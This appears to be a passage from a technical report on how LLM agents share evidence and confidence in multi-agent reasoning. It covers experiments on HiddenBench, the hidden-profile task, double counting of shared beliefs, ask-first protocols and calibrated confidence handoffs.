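In these experiments the agents could only choose which facts to send. A program copied the values into the message, which helped more than it might seem, because no agent could reword them.

*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of forwarding evidence on HiddenBench, a test in which each agent holds only some of the facts. When Qwen3-8B agents received the sender's own restatement of a fact instead of the original sentence, accuracy fell by 35 to 51 percentage points. A neutral paraphrase by a language model lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop. Most of the restatements came from agents that favoured a wrong answer at the time. Some added a verdict to the fact, and some turned a hazard into its opposite.

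Agents also have to pick the right facts. When Chu and Shen's agents chose their facts for the order task independently, with 32 tokens each, both Qwen models got all 60 cases right. When the agents took turns discussing the task within a total of 64 tokens, the smaller model got 50 right and the larger 53. In all 17 errors, a needed fact was missing, and the same models answered those cases correctly when they had all the facts. The facts went missing because splitting the limit left the first speaker with 21 tokens and advice to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted in 19. "Getting agents to share what only one of them knows" covers groups that never mention the decisive fact even when they have room for it.

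### Asking before answering

Sometimes the sender can't know which fact the receiver will need. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a repair manual with 16 or 64 error codes, each marked as needing service or not. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it must cover every code that might come up.

According to communication theory, if an agent doesn't know which code the other agent is asking about, the message it sends must grow in proportion to the number of entries in the manual to answer reliably. If the other agent first names the code, a manual with 64 entries requires only 6 bits for the question and 1 for the answer.

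With a 64-token limit, letting the receiver ask first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 for both Qwen models, while sending as many rows as would fit gave 74. Only seven rows fitted, and they included the needed row in 29 cases, so many of the 74 correct answers were guesses. Both methods scored 100 when everyone could see the error code from the start, so the gain came from telling the sender what to look for, not from the extra turn itself.

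A more compact way of writing the manual removed the advantage. Chu and Shen had a program write the table as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries. A complete 64-entry table and the query then took only 28–33 tokens together. The one-shot message and the question-first method both gave correct answers for all 50 manuals tested this way.

Sending the complete table can fail too. Its 1,024 entries fitted within 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model misread it in 3 of 25 cases. The message was complete, so this was an uptake failure. When Chu and Shen raised the model's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly from the same prompts. The section "Testing where the loss occurs" discusses such tests of the receiver further.

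Asking first shortens the delivered text but increases computation. For the smaller manuals, it cut the delivered text from 61 tokens to 28 but needed three model calls instead of one. The larger Qwen model processed about 12,200 tokens per case instead of 4,700. For the table with 1,024 entries, asking first used about eight times as much computation as sending the compact table.

The ask-first method also fails if the agent doesn't ask. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got slightly fewer answers right when asking first (35) than without asking (37). It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right row reached the reader. The smaller Qwen model also occasionally sent an empty question. All 18 of its errors in the turn-taking versions of the task followed a missing question, and in 17 of them it was completely certain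 of its answer.

More open-ended conversation is harder still. *MT-PingEval* (2026) tests language models on games in which the players hold private information, and varies the number of turns while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. The models generally failed to improve with more turns and often got worse, partly because they used tokens on apologies and uncritical agreement. A designer who wants the benefit of asking first should probably require one specific question and reject an empty one, instead of letting the agents talk freely.

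### How repeated sharing produces false agreement

When agents exchange probabilities over several rounds, the double counting from the machine example can compound. Suppose that agents A and B each started by putting the cache at 50%, and moved to 60% only because of a server log they have both read. Since they have the same evidence, both should stay at 60%. If each instead treats the other's figure as new evidence and multiplies its own odds by the other's, both go from odds of 1.5 to 2.25, or 69%. A second exchange takes them to 84%, and a third to 96%. Both are now nearly certain, although neither has looked at anything new.

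Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation (*Belief sharing*, 2024). Their agents were programs that update beliefs by an approximate form of Bayes' rule, not language models. Two agents were looking for an object in a network of locations, and both began with a slight belief that it was at location 11 or 13. The researchers kept them from gathering further evidence, but their confidence in those two locations kept growing as they sent each other their current beliefs.

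In a second simulation, four agents all began with a strong but false belief that an object was in location 1. They were free to move, and each eventually went there and saw no object. Even then, none of them could rule the location out, because the beliefs it received from the other three outweighed what it had seen.

This happens because each agent adds its earlier belief, its new observation and the message together on a logarithmic scale. If the message is the other agent's *posterior*, its full belief after taking in the evidence, then it contains that agent's earlier belief as well as its observation. Any part of the earlier belief that the two agents share is counted twice. An ideal reasoner would discount what it had already heard, and the corrected pooling rule does this for a single round. After that round, everything the agents have told each other is also shared evidence, so the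 receiving agent would have to discount that too.

Çatal and colleagues propose to fix this by sending only the *likelihood*, which is how strongly the new observation favours each possibility. In the machine example, each agent would send the factor 7/3 instead of 90.3%. The reader starts from odds of 4, multiplies by 7/3 three times, and reaches 98.1% without having to correct anything. In the simulations, sending likelihoods removed both problems but didn't help the agents find the object more often overall. In a broader test, agents that shared likelihoods did about as well as those that shared full beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate.

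Sending likelihoods doesn't help if two agents unknowingly report the same observation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the reader can't detect this from the reports alone. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 50%, and two reports, each 70% reliable, both indicate a fault. The probability rises to 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, and to 84.5% if the two are independent. The reader sees identical text in both cases, so any single answer must be off by at least 7 points in one of them. Each message therefore has to include where its evidence came from.

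Bara also measured the effect with a small language model, which read invented memos about a company and estimated its revenue. A simple formula combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the simple formula did as well as one that accounted for the sources.

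Rereading one source can help, because a second reader may catch what the first misread. According to Bara, m related reports are worth m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. By Bara's estimates, 32 readings of one memo would be worth about three independent reports if the misreadings were unrelated. But copies of one model tend to misread a memo in the same way, which raises ρ to about 0.8 and makes the 32 readings worth only slightly more than one independent report.

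An instruction to count each source once can worsen the answers of a model that already weighs evidence well. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated exactly how the reports from one source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probability without further help. When reports from one source erred independently, the instruction made both models discard good evidence, which pushed their answers off by roughly 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical copies nearly the weight of three independent reports. The instruction improved its answers when the reports were copies but worsened them when the reports were independent. Capable models do better with a plain statement of where each report came from and what it has in common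 with the others, though real agents will rarely be able to state this as exactly as the study's prompts did.

### A rule for choosing

A verdict is enough when the receiver only has to carry out the decision and the remaining doubt wouldn't change what it does. For example, if the same team looks after both the cache and the database, an agent that only has to wake that team doesn't need to know how likely it is that the problem is in one or the other.

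A probability is enough when the weight of each agent's evidence doesn't depend on what the others have found. The sender should also give the shared evidence it started from, or send only the factor by which its own finding changes the odds. These figures must be well calibrated, or the receiver may do no better than it would with a verdict.

Agents should send the evidence when its meaning depends on something another agent knows. Suppose agent A sees that errors began at 14:02 and agent B sees that a database backup began at 14:02. Neither time is suspicious alone, and if the agents sent only probabilities, even honest ones, the receiver wouldn't learn that the times match. If there is too much evidence to send and the sender can't tell which part matters, the receiver should first state what it needs.

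When an agent sends evidence, a few facts in their original wording, with their sources, are likely to be more useful than a full transcript. In Shi and colleagues' mazes, agents that received the other agent's full response, including its reasoning, almost never succeeded, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes with the whole map.

The rule is easier to apply in these experiments than in practice. Chu and Shen used synthetic tasks with a known probability for every combination of facts, and they leave open how far the results carry over to other settings. Nobody knows those probabilities for a real server fault, so nobody can calculate the reporting loss or be sure that two findings are independent. A designer can estimate the loss by running the agents on past faults with known causes, once with pooled probabilities and once with the facts, and comparing the log loss.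 The difference in log loss also includes the agents' mistakes in estimating and reading, as it did with the smaller Qwen model.

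## Getting agents to share what only one of them knows

Even when agents have plenty of room in their messages, they often repeat what everyone already knows and leave out the one fact that would change the decision. Groups of people do this too, and researchers now test language models with a task that psychologists designed for people.

### The hidden-profile task

In the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, a group has to choose between several options. Every member knows the shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and everyone's private facts together reveal the right option. Nobody knows which of their own facts the others lack. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones, and chose correctly less often than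 groups whose members all had every fact.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) includes an example in which four community leaders must evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know these seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, which has a usable school that lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the walking trails, which makes North Hill look like the worst choice.

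Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out West City, because the bridge will flood. The truck and the fire together rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, whose driveway is still open. None of these facts looks decisive alone, and the river level could suggest that the bridge is safe. Like the two connector types in the previous section, the facts are complements, so the leaders need to exchange them, not just their confidence in each destination.

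### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. The researchers applied this filter before any discussion, so they didn't select tasks on which discussion was known to fail.

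The study covered 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, broadly the 2025 generation. The prompt didn't mention that the agents had different facts, and it asked for messages of one or two sentences. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Nearly all the tasks have three options, so random guessing would do about as well as the groups. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano was no more accurate after discussion than before it.

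Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned a small bonus for a correct answer. The table compares their accuracy with that of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the same tasks.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

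Discussion closed just over half the gap for people but less than a third of it for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts.

### Why the facts stay private

According to Li and colleagues, agents can use a fact once somebody states it, but they don't consider what others might know and haven't said.

There is good evidence that agents can use the facts once they are shared. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers automatically added everything an agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, another 2025 model. They also tried adding a "secretary" agent that summarised the discussion after each round but couldn't include facts that no agent had mentioned. This helped less, raising accuracy to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

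A training experiment with a newer model supports the same conclusion. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, on its own opening messages, keeping only those that stated every private fact the agent had. The training made agents better at disclosing facts but not at reasoning from them. A single agent with all the facts was no more accurate afterward, at about 93%, but group accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points on the tasks that a single agent could solve both before and after training.

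It is less clear that agents stay silent because they don't think about what others know. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts from the start. If the only problem had been that agents didn't know their facts differed, telling them should have helped more. The limit of one or two sentences may have kept some facts out, and agents may also leave out facts that seem unimportant on their own.

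Whatever the reason, agents share very little of their private information. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full during two-round HiddenBench discussions. This figure comes from text matching, which misses paraphrases, but reading the discussion also made decisions worse. A separate copy of the model chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the whole discussion, 35.9% with no notes, and 89.7% with all the facts. Reading the discussion probably hurt accuracy because it mostly repeated the shared facts that favour the wrong option.

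### More rounds, different prompts and larger groups

Li and colleagues tried several simpler remedies with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. With more discussion, accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 20.0% after 10 and 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the drop is not much larger than the uncertainty in the measurements.

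Prompting the agents to be cooperative gave 20–24% accuracy, and prompting them to reason step by step gave 22.2%. Highly confrontational agents averaged 25.8% but never produced a correct majority. Making just one of the four agents a dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, so a designer can't assume a dissenter will help.

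Discussion generally helped larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and only 0.6 in groups of seven, although groups of six gained more than groups of five. Li and colleagues had to create new tasks for groups of more than four, and used only five for each size, so the differences may partly reflect the tasks.

### A protocol that asks for facts

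A change in what each message had to contain worked much better. Li and colleagues gave four agents this procedure:

1. *Exchange*, for two rounds. Each agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. *Decide*, for one round. Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

On the 18 tasks from the disclosure test, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The starting points are oddly low compared with the rest of the study, where GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on all 58 four-agent tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or the baseline discussions ran differently, so the gain on the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

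With four agents, the procedure takes 12 messages, compared with 60 in a 15-round discussion where each agent speaks once per round, though each of the 12 has to cover more.

The agents don't need to be told which facts the others lack, but each must still judge which of its own facts are relevant. This is easy in HiddenBench, where a typical agent has about four shared facts and one private fact. Over two rounds it can state two to four of the five, so if it avoids repeating facts already stated, it will soon reach the private one. The judgment is harder for an agent that has run dozens of commands on a faulty server, because it has far more findings to choose from.

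Asking for a reason against the leading option also suits this test particularly well, because a hidden profile is designed so that the private facts together count against that option. Li and colleagues tested both requests together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

### Forwarding facts with a newer model

He et al. ran HiddenBench with four agents using Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. They also measured how many tokens the group wrote, as a multiple of what one agent uses when it works alone.

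| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts differ | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| All their facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Private facts only, word for word | 95.9% | 6.2 |

Forwarding only the facts was the most accurate of these methods and used the fewest tokens. It did about as well as a single agent with every fact and the same token budget, which scored 94.2%. When agents added comments, their arguments sometimes misled even a reader who had all the facts, much as the senders' restatements misled Qwen3-8B agents in the previous section. The hint also helped this newer model, raising its accuracy in two-round discussions from 68.8% to about 78%.

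This method depends on the test's software already having a list of the facts. The software copies them word for word and rejects any forwarded line that isn't on the list. A server log isn't divided into facts, and much of agent A's job is working out what counts as one. The nearest practical equivalent may be to forward selected tool results unchanged, since the software can identify those.

The 68.8% for ordinary discussion is more than twice the average of the 2025 models, but newer models don't always do this well. In Imel and colleagues' two-round discussions, groups of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents reached a correct majority only 24.6% of the time. Imel and colleagues had switched off the model's extended reasoning, and the set-ups differed in other ways, so the two results are weak evidence of which model collaborates better.

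### Rewarding agents for informing each other

Agents can also learn to share through training that rewards useful messages. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, had agents choose the option with the highest total in a table of ratings. Each agent saw only part of the table. After each message, a program calculated the probability that every agent should give to the correct option, based on the ratings it now had. The value of a message was the amount by which it reduced

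−Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows),

where the sum runs over all the agents. If a rating raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already has is worth nothing. The program also rewarded questions, according to how much a truthful answer would help, and penalised invented ratings.

After this training, Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, improved from 64.2% to 75.0% on HiddenBench, a benchmark it hadn't trained on. It reached 67.3% when training rewarded only the team's final result. Chen and colleagues used their own form of discussion, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

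The share of private facts that Qwen3-8B agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Disclosure can't fully explain accuracy, because before training, the smaller Qwen3-4B disclosed only 24.5% of its private facts but scored 64.6%, about the same as Qwen3-8B. The reward requires a task in which a program can calculate the value of every fact, so the researchers trained on tables instead of realistic problems.

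### When the private facts mislead

The private facts in a hidden profile point to the right answer, but in real work a finding that only one agent has may be a distraction. Imel and colleagues studied this in a common arrangement, where software reduces a discussion to short notes and a separate model decides from the notes alone.

On HiddenBench, keeping the facts that the fewest agents had stated seemed to work very well. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, was right 91.3% of the time when given notes with only the private facts, about 70% with all the facts, and 5.6% with only the shared facts.

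To test the rule more fairly, the researchers built CrossProfile, a set of 60 decisions with twelve facts each. Five facts support the right option, three favour a competitor and four are irrelevant. In one decision, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier, and one candidate passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are true and relevant, but only the slow repair response supports the right choice, which is a different supplier. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied whether all four agents or only one knew each kind of fact. Scripted agents stated everything they knew, so any loss came from the notes or the model that read them.

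The notes had room for roughly 60% of the material. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.0% accuracy when the notes kept the rarest facts and 64.5% when they kept facts chosen at random. For this model and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, keeping the rarest facts gave 90–97% accuracy when the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones were shared, but 18–40% when this was reversed.

Keeping relevant facts first did better on average, at 72.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. But it scored 22 points lower than the rarest-first rule in the classic hidden profile with private irrelevant facts, because the misleading facts were relevant too. Perfect relevance labels didn't fix this. Accuracy depended mainly on how strongly the facts in the notes favoured the right option overall, which software can't determine in advance.

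Even complete notes can mislead if they list who stated each fact. In the same hidden-profile case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time when the notes named the agents who had stated each fact, and 97.2% of the time without the names. The model gave extra weight to facts with several names, although all four agents knew those facts only because the researchers had given them to everyone. But when the shared facts were the useful ones, removing the names lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10.6 points. Notes should therefore give each fact's original source instead of a list of the agents who stated it.

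## Passing on confidence

A message can contain the right facts and still mislead the recipient about how strongly they support its conclusion. Even if agent A says how sure it is, agent B may end up more or less confident than agent A.

### Internal, stated and inferred confidence

The sender's internal uncertainty is how unsure it is of a claim before it writes the message. Researchers estimate this from the model's token probabilities, from a small classifier trained on its hidden states, or by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. The sender's stated confidence is the number or word it puts in the message. The receiver's inferred confidence is the probability it gives the claim after reading the message. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that older mathematical models of opinion treat the opinion someone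 holds and the one they state as the same quantity. For language models, researchers have to measure the two separately.

Suppose agent B is deciding whether to rebuild the shop's cache. Rebuilding saves $1,000 if the cache is at fault and costs $3,000 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the cache is at fault, the expected gain is 1,000p − 3,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. Agent A is 60% sure that the cache is at fault and writes "The cache is likely the cause." Agent B reads "likely" as 80%, expects to gain $200, and rebuilds the cache. If agent B had used agent A's 60%, it would have calculated an expected loss of $600.

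Two agents can take "likely" to mean different probabilities and both be using the word normally. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects older studies of how people read expressions of probability. The mean reading of "likely" was 72% in one study, and the middle half of readings ran from 55% to 85% in another.

If agent A's 60% is accurate, agent B adds only 0.10 nats to its expected log loss by reading "likely" as 80%, compared with about 1.2 nats when it took the unqualified claim as 99% certain. Agent B still makes the wrong decision, because the decision threshold lies between 60% and 80%.

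*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term *faithful calibration* for agreement between a model's internal confidence and the confidence its wording conveys. A response of L sentences scores

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(sₗ) − conf(sₗ)|,

where conf is the model's internal confidence in a sentence and dec is how confident the sentence sounds to people. If people read "likely" as agent B does, agent A's sentence scores 0.8. A perfect score wouldn't make the agent reliable. If agent A were 90% sure of claims that turned out true 60% of the time, and conveyed exactly 90%, its messages would be faithful but badly calibrated.

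### Confidence laundering

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* uses its title term for cases where an agent's output hides how uncertain its decision was, and the next agent trusts it too much. Suppose an agent has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. The agent's uncertainty is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The software sends only the top query, so the receiver gets the same text in both cases.

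The output format makes this worse. A valid tool call runs even if the agent was unsure about making it, and a completed data field looks as though somebody checked it.

A near-tie isn't always a warning, though, because the three queries may just be different wordings of one question.

### Four ways to carry doubt

The same paper tests how well four kinds of handoff convey the sender's uncertainty. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters used web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several sources. The researchers had it answer each question 20 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the entropy across the groups to label the model's uncertainty as high or low. They then tested whether a predictor could recover the label from what the model handed over.

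| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and verbal explanation | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and signal from hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random high-uncertainty case above a random low-uncertainty one, so guessing scores 0.5. It is a better measure than accuracy here because the labels were unbalanced. By the paper's strict definition, 77–82% of the questions were high-uncertainty. If the comparison used that definition, a predictor that always answered "high" would be right about 79% of the time, making it more accurate than the numerical score and as accurate as the verbal explanation.

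The score's weak result reflects a poor score and doesn't show that numbers are a poor way to convey doubt. The label came from the spread of the 20 answers, which the sender could have summarised in one or two numbers. The hidden states also had an advantage because they came from the same model whose answers determined the labels.

Those labels measure how much the model's answers vary, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. The researchers chose a small model because its uncertainty varied visibly across questions, and much larger models may behave differently. The comparison tested whether the predictor could detect uncertainty, but not whether a receiver made better decisions.

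The receiver would have learned almost nothing about the sender's doubt from a question's difficulty label. The sending model was highly uncertain on 78% of the questions that HotpotQA labels easy, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones.

### What people lose when they retell a forecast

People also drop information about reliability. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had 540 people listen to short forecasts about house prices and a retailer's revenue, then record voice messages passing them on. Each forecast argued for an increase or a decrease, and sounded either reliable or unreliable. Some forecasts conveyed this only through a few words such as "definitely" or "possibly", while others also used the speaker's fluency, sources and credentials. Participants had a better chance of winning $20 the closer their message came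 to changing listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. Another 1,510 people heard either originals or retellings.

Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved listeners' beliefs about what the speaker predicted by 1.37 standard deviations if they heard the original and 0.88 if they heard a retelling, a loss of about a third. Switching from an unreliable forecast to a reliable one moved their beliefs about reliability by 1.18 standard deviations for originals and 0.12 for retellings, a loss of about 90%. These losses occurred in a single retelling; "Sending information down a relay chain" covers what happens to hedges over many retellings.

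Retelling made unreliable forecasts sound more reliable and reliable ones sound less so. People who heard the original forecasts changed their own predictions about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings changed theirs by about the same amount after either.

Information about reliability was still lost when the speaker gave exact figures. In a second version, with 181 people retelling and 834 listening, the speaker also stated a predicted change, such as 8%, and a confidence of either 10% or 90%. About half of the retellings mentioned reliability, but only a quarter repeated the confidence figure. Listeners lost 12.8% of the information about the forecast and 88.8% of the information about its reliability.

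The people retelling the forecasts knew that reliability mattered. On average, they estimated a 68% chance that conveying it would help them win the bonus, compared with 71% for conveying the forecast itself. They also remembered the forecast's reliability when asked afterward. Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability didn't come to mind while people were speaking. In one experiment, the recording page reminded people in large red letters to convey both. The loss of reliability fell to 39%, compared with 65% when people were paid to convey both but saw no reminder, but the loss of the forecast itself rose from 40% to 53%.

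Listeners rarely give such a reminder. In a large collection of British conversations, a language model found 19,863 questions about second-hand information, and only two were about how certain or reliable the answer was.

This is only indirect evidence about agents. People spoke from memory, whereas an agent writing a handoff often still has the original wording in its context. But a reminder is easy to try. For example, a handoff form can include a required field for confidence, which people almost never ask about.

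### How well agents state their own confidence

A required confidence field helps only if the agent fills it in accurately. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between agents, the agents' initial answers were right in 75% of 24,500 cases. Their stated confidence averaged 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong. A receiving agent that trusted these figures would see little reason to check either kind of answer, though one that knew the agents' record might treat 97% as a weak warning.

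Lowering every confidence figure wouldn't fix this. Models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average, but on easier questions in one test they stated 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time. Their confidence varied too little with difficulty. They also favoured round numbers. Models without extended reasoning gave multiples of five 91.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

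Models may overstate their confidence less in words than in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model cases in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words, in 27% when it could show doubt by declining to answer, and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale where 5 meant "certain". These figures come from one model and one scale, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

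Developers can also train how a model words its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) ties each hedge to a fixed range of probabilities, based on how people interpret the words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording after the model has answered. This method can't improve on the confidence estimate it starts from, and the most dependable estimate it tested requires several answers to the same question, which takes a lot of compute.

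### Whether receivers act on stated confidence

The most direct evidence comes from Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They trained pairs of Qwen3-8B agents. In a search task, the first agent answered part of a question and sent the second its answer, its evidence and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right. The second agent could search further before answering the whole question. In a mathematics task, the first agent proposed a full solution and the second reviewed it.

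During training, each agent earned a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is its confidence. This rewards accurate confidence. If an agent is right 60% of the time, reporting 60% earns 0.76 on average, while reporting 99% earns 0.61. The software, not the agent, calculated c from the model's scores for two designated tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and put it in the report.

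Fan and colleagues then changed only this number and measured the accuracy of the second agent's final answers.

| Confidence the second agent received | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's real figure | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| A note that it was unavailable | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random figure | 49.3% | 73.1% |

When the confidence figure was low, the second agent searched more or revised the proposed solution more often. These agents had learned to rely on the figure, so removing it may overstate how much it helps. But agents trained without any confidence figure reached only 47.5% on the search task, so most of the benefit seems real. In mathematics, the second agent could judge the solution directly, so a missing figure did little harm, though a random one did more.

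Fan and colleagues also conclude from another comparison that uncalibrated confidence can be worse than none. But in that comparison they removed the calibration training from the receiver rather than the sender, so the random figures are better evidence.

When the agents wrote their confidence in the text instead, accuracy on the search task was 50.0%. On logic questions, the first agent's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, compared with 0.75 for the calculated figure. The software took the calculated figure from inside the model, but it reached the receiver as an ordinary number, which limits the case for sending hidden states.

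Receivers without such training benefit less consistently. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) instructs debating agents to pay special attention to each other's confidence scores. In Fan and colleagues' tests, this method scored 46.8% on the search task, compared with 41.5% for untrained agents that sent no confidence scores. In mathematics it did worse, scoring 52.4% compared with 60.2%. The methods differ in other ways too, so confidence scores alone may not explain these gaps.

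*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of debate, weighting answers by confidence moves beliefs toward the right answer on average. Without the weights, the expected belief does not change. The proof requires confident answers to be right more often than unconfident ones. Agents that state 99.5% confidence when right and 97.2% when wrong meet this condition on average. But if weights are proportional to confidence, right answers get only about 2% more weight than wrong ones.

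The wording of a message affects the receiver's belief even when the stated percentage stays the same. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters a starting belief and another agent's percentage, phrased neutrally, assertively, with hedges or at length. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, average belief in the test claims ended at 76% under neutral wording, 49% under hedged wording and 48% under assertive wording. Assertive wording therefore lowered belief about as much as hedging did, relative to neutral wording, as small effects in single exchanges accumulated.

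Receivers also respond to pressure that comes with no evidence. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents on audit estimates. A colleague's unsupported challenge changed some estimates in eleven of twelve model settings, all except GPT-6 Astra. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model's confidence fell about nine times as much when none of its peers committed to an answer as when six did.

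An overconfident message is probably most harmful when the receiver can't judge the claim. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that each of twelve models tended to conform most to the group on the tasks that were hardest for other models.

### Numbers, words, ranges and reasons for doubt

A confidence level stated as a number is short, and a designer can compare it with how often such claims turn out true. Software can also act on it without relying on the receiving agent to interpret it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that send each query to the cheapest agent whose confidence is above a threshold. But an agent may write 95% by default, and the precise figure hides its lack of support. Even an accurate number gives the receiver no way to resolve the doubt.

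Words suit a sender that has only a rough sense of its confidence, but different readers can take the same word to mean very different probabilities. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and read "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models read such words much as people do, except that a model's own belief about the claim distorted its reading. If agent B already suspects the cache, it may read "likely" as a higher probability and so count its own suspicion twice. An agreed list that assigns a probability to each word would reduce this problem, but a sender using such a list might as well give the number.

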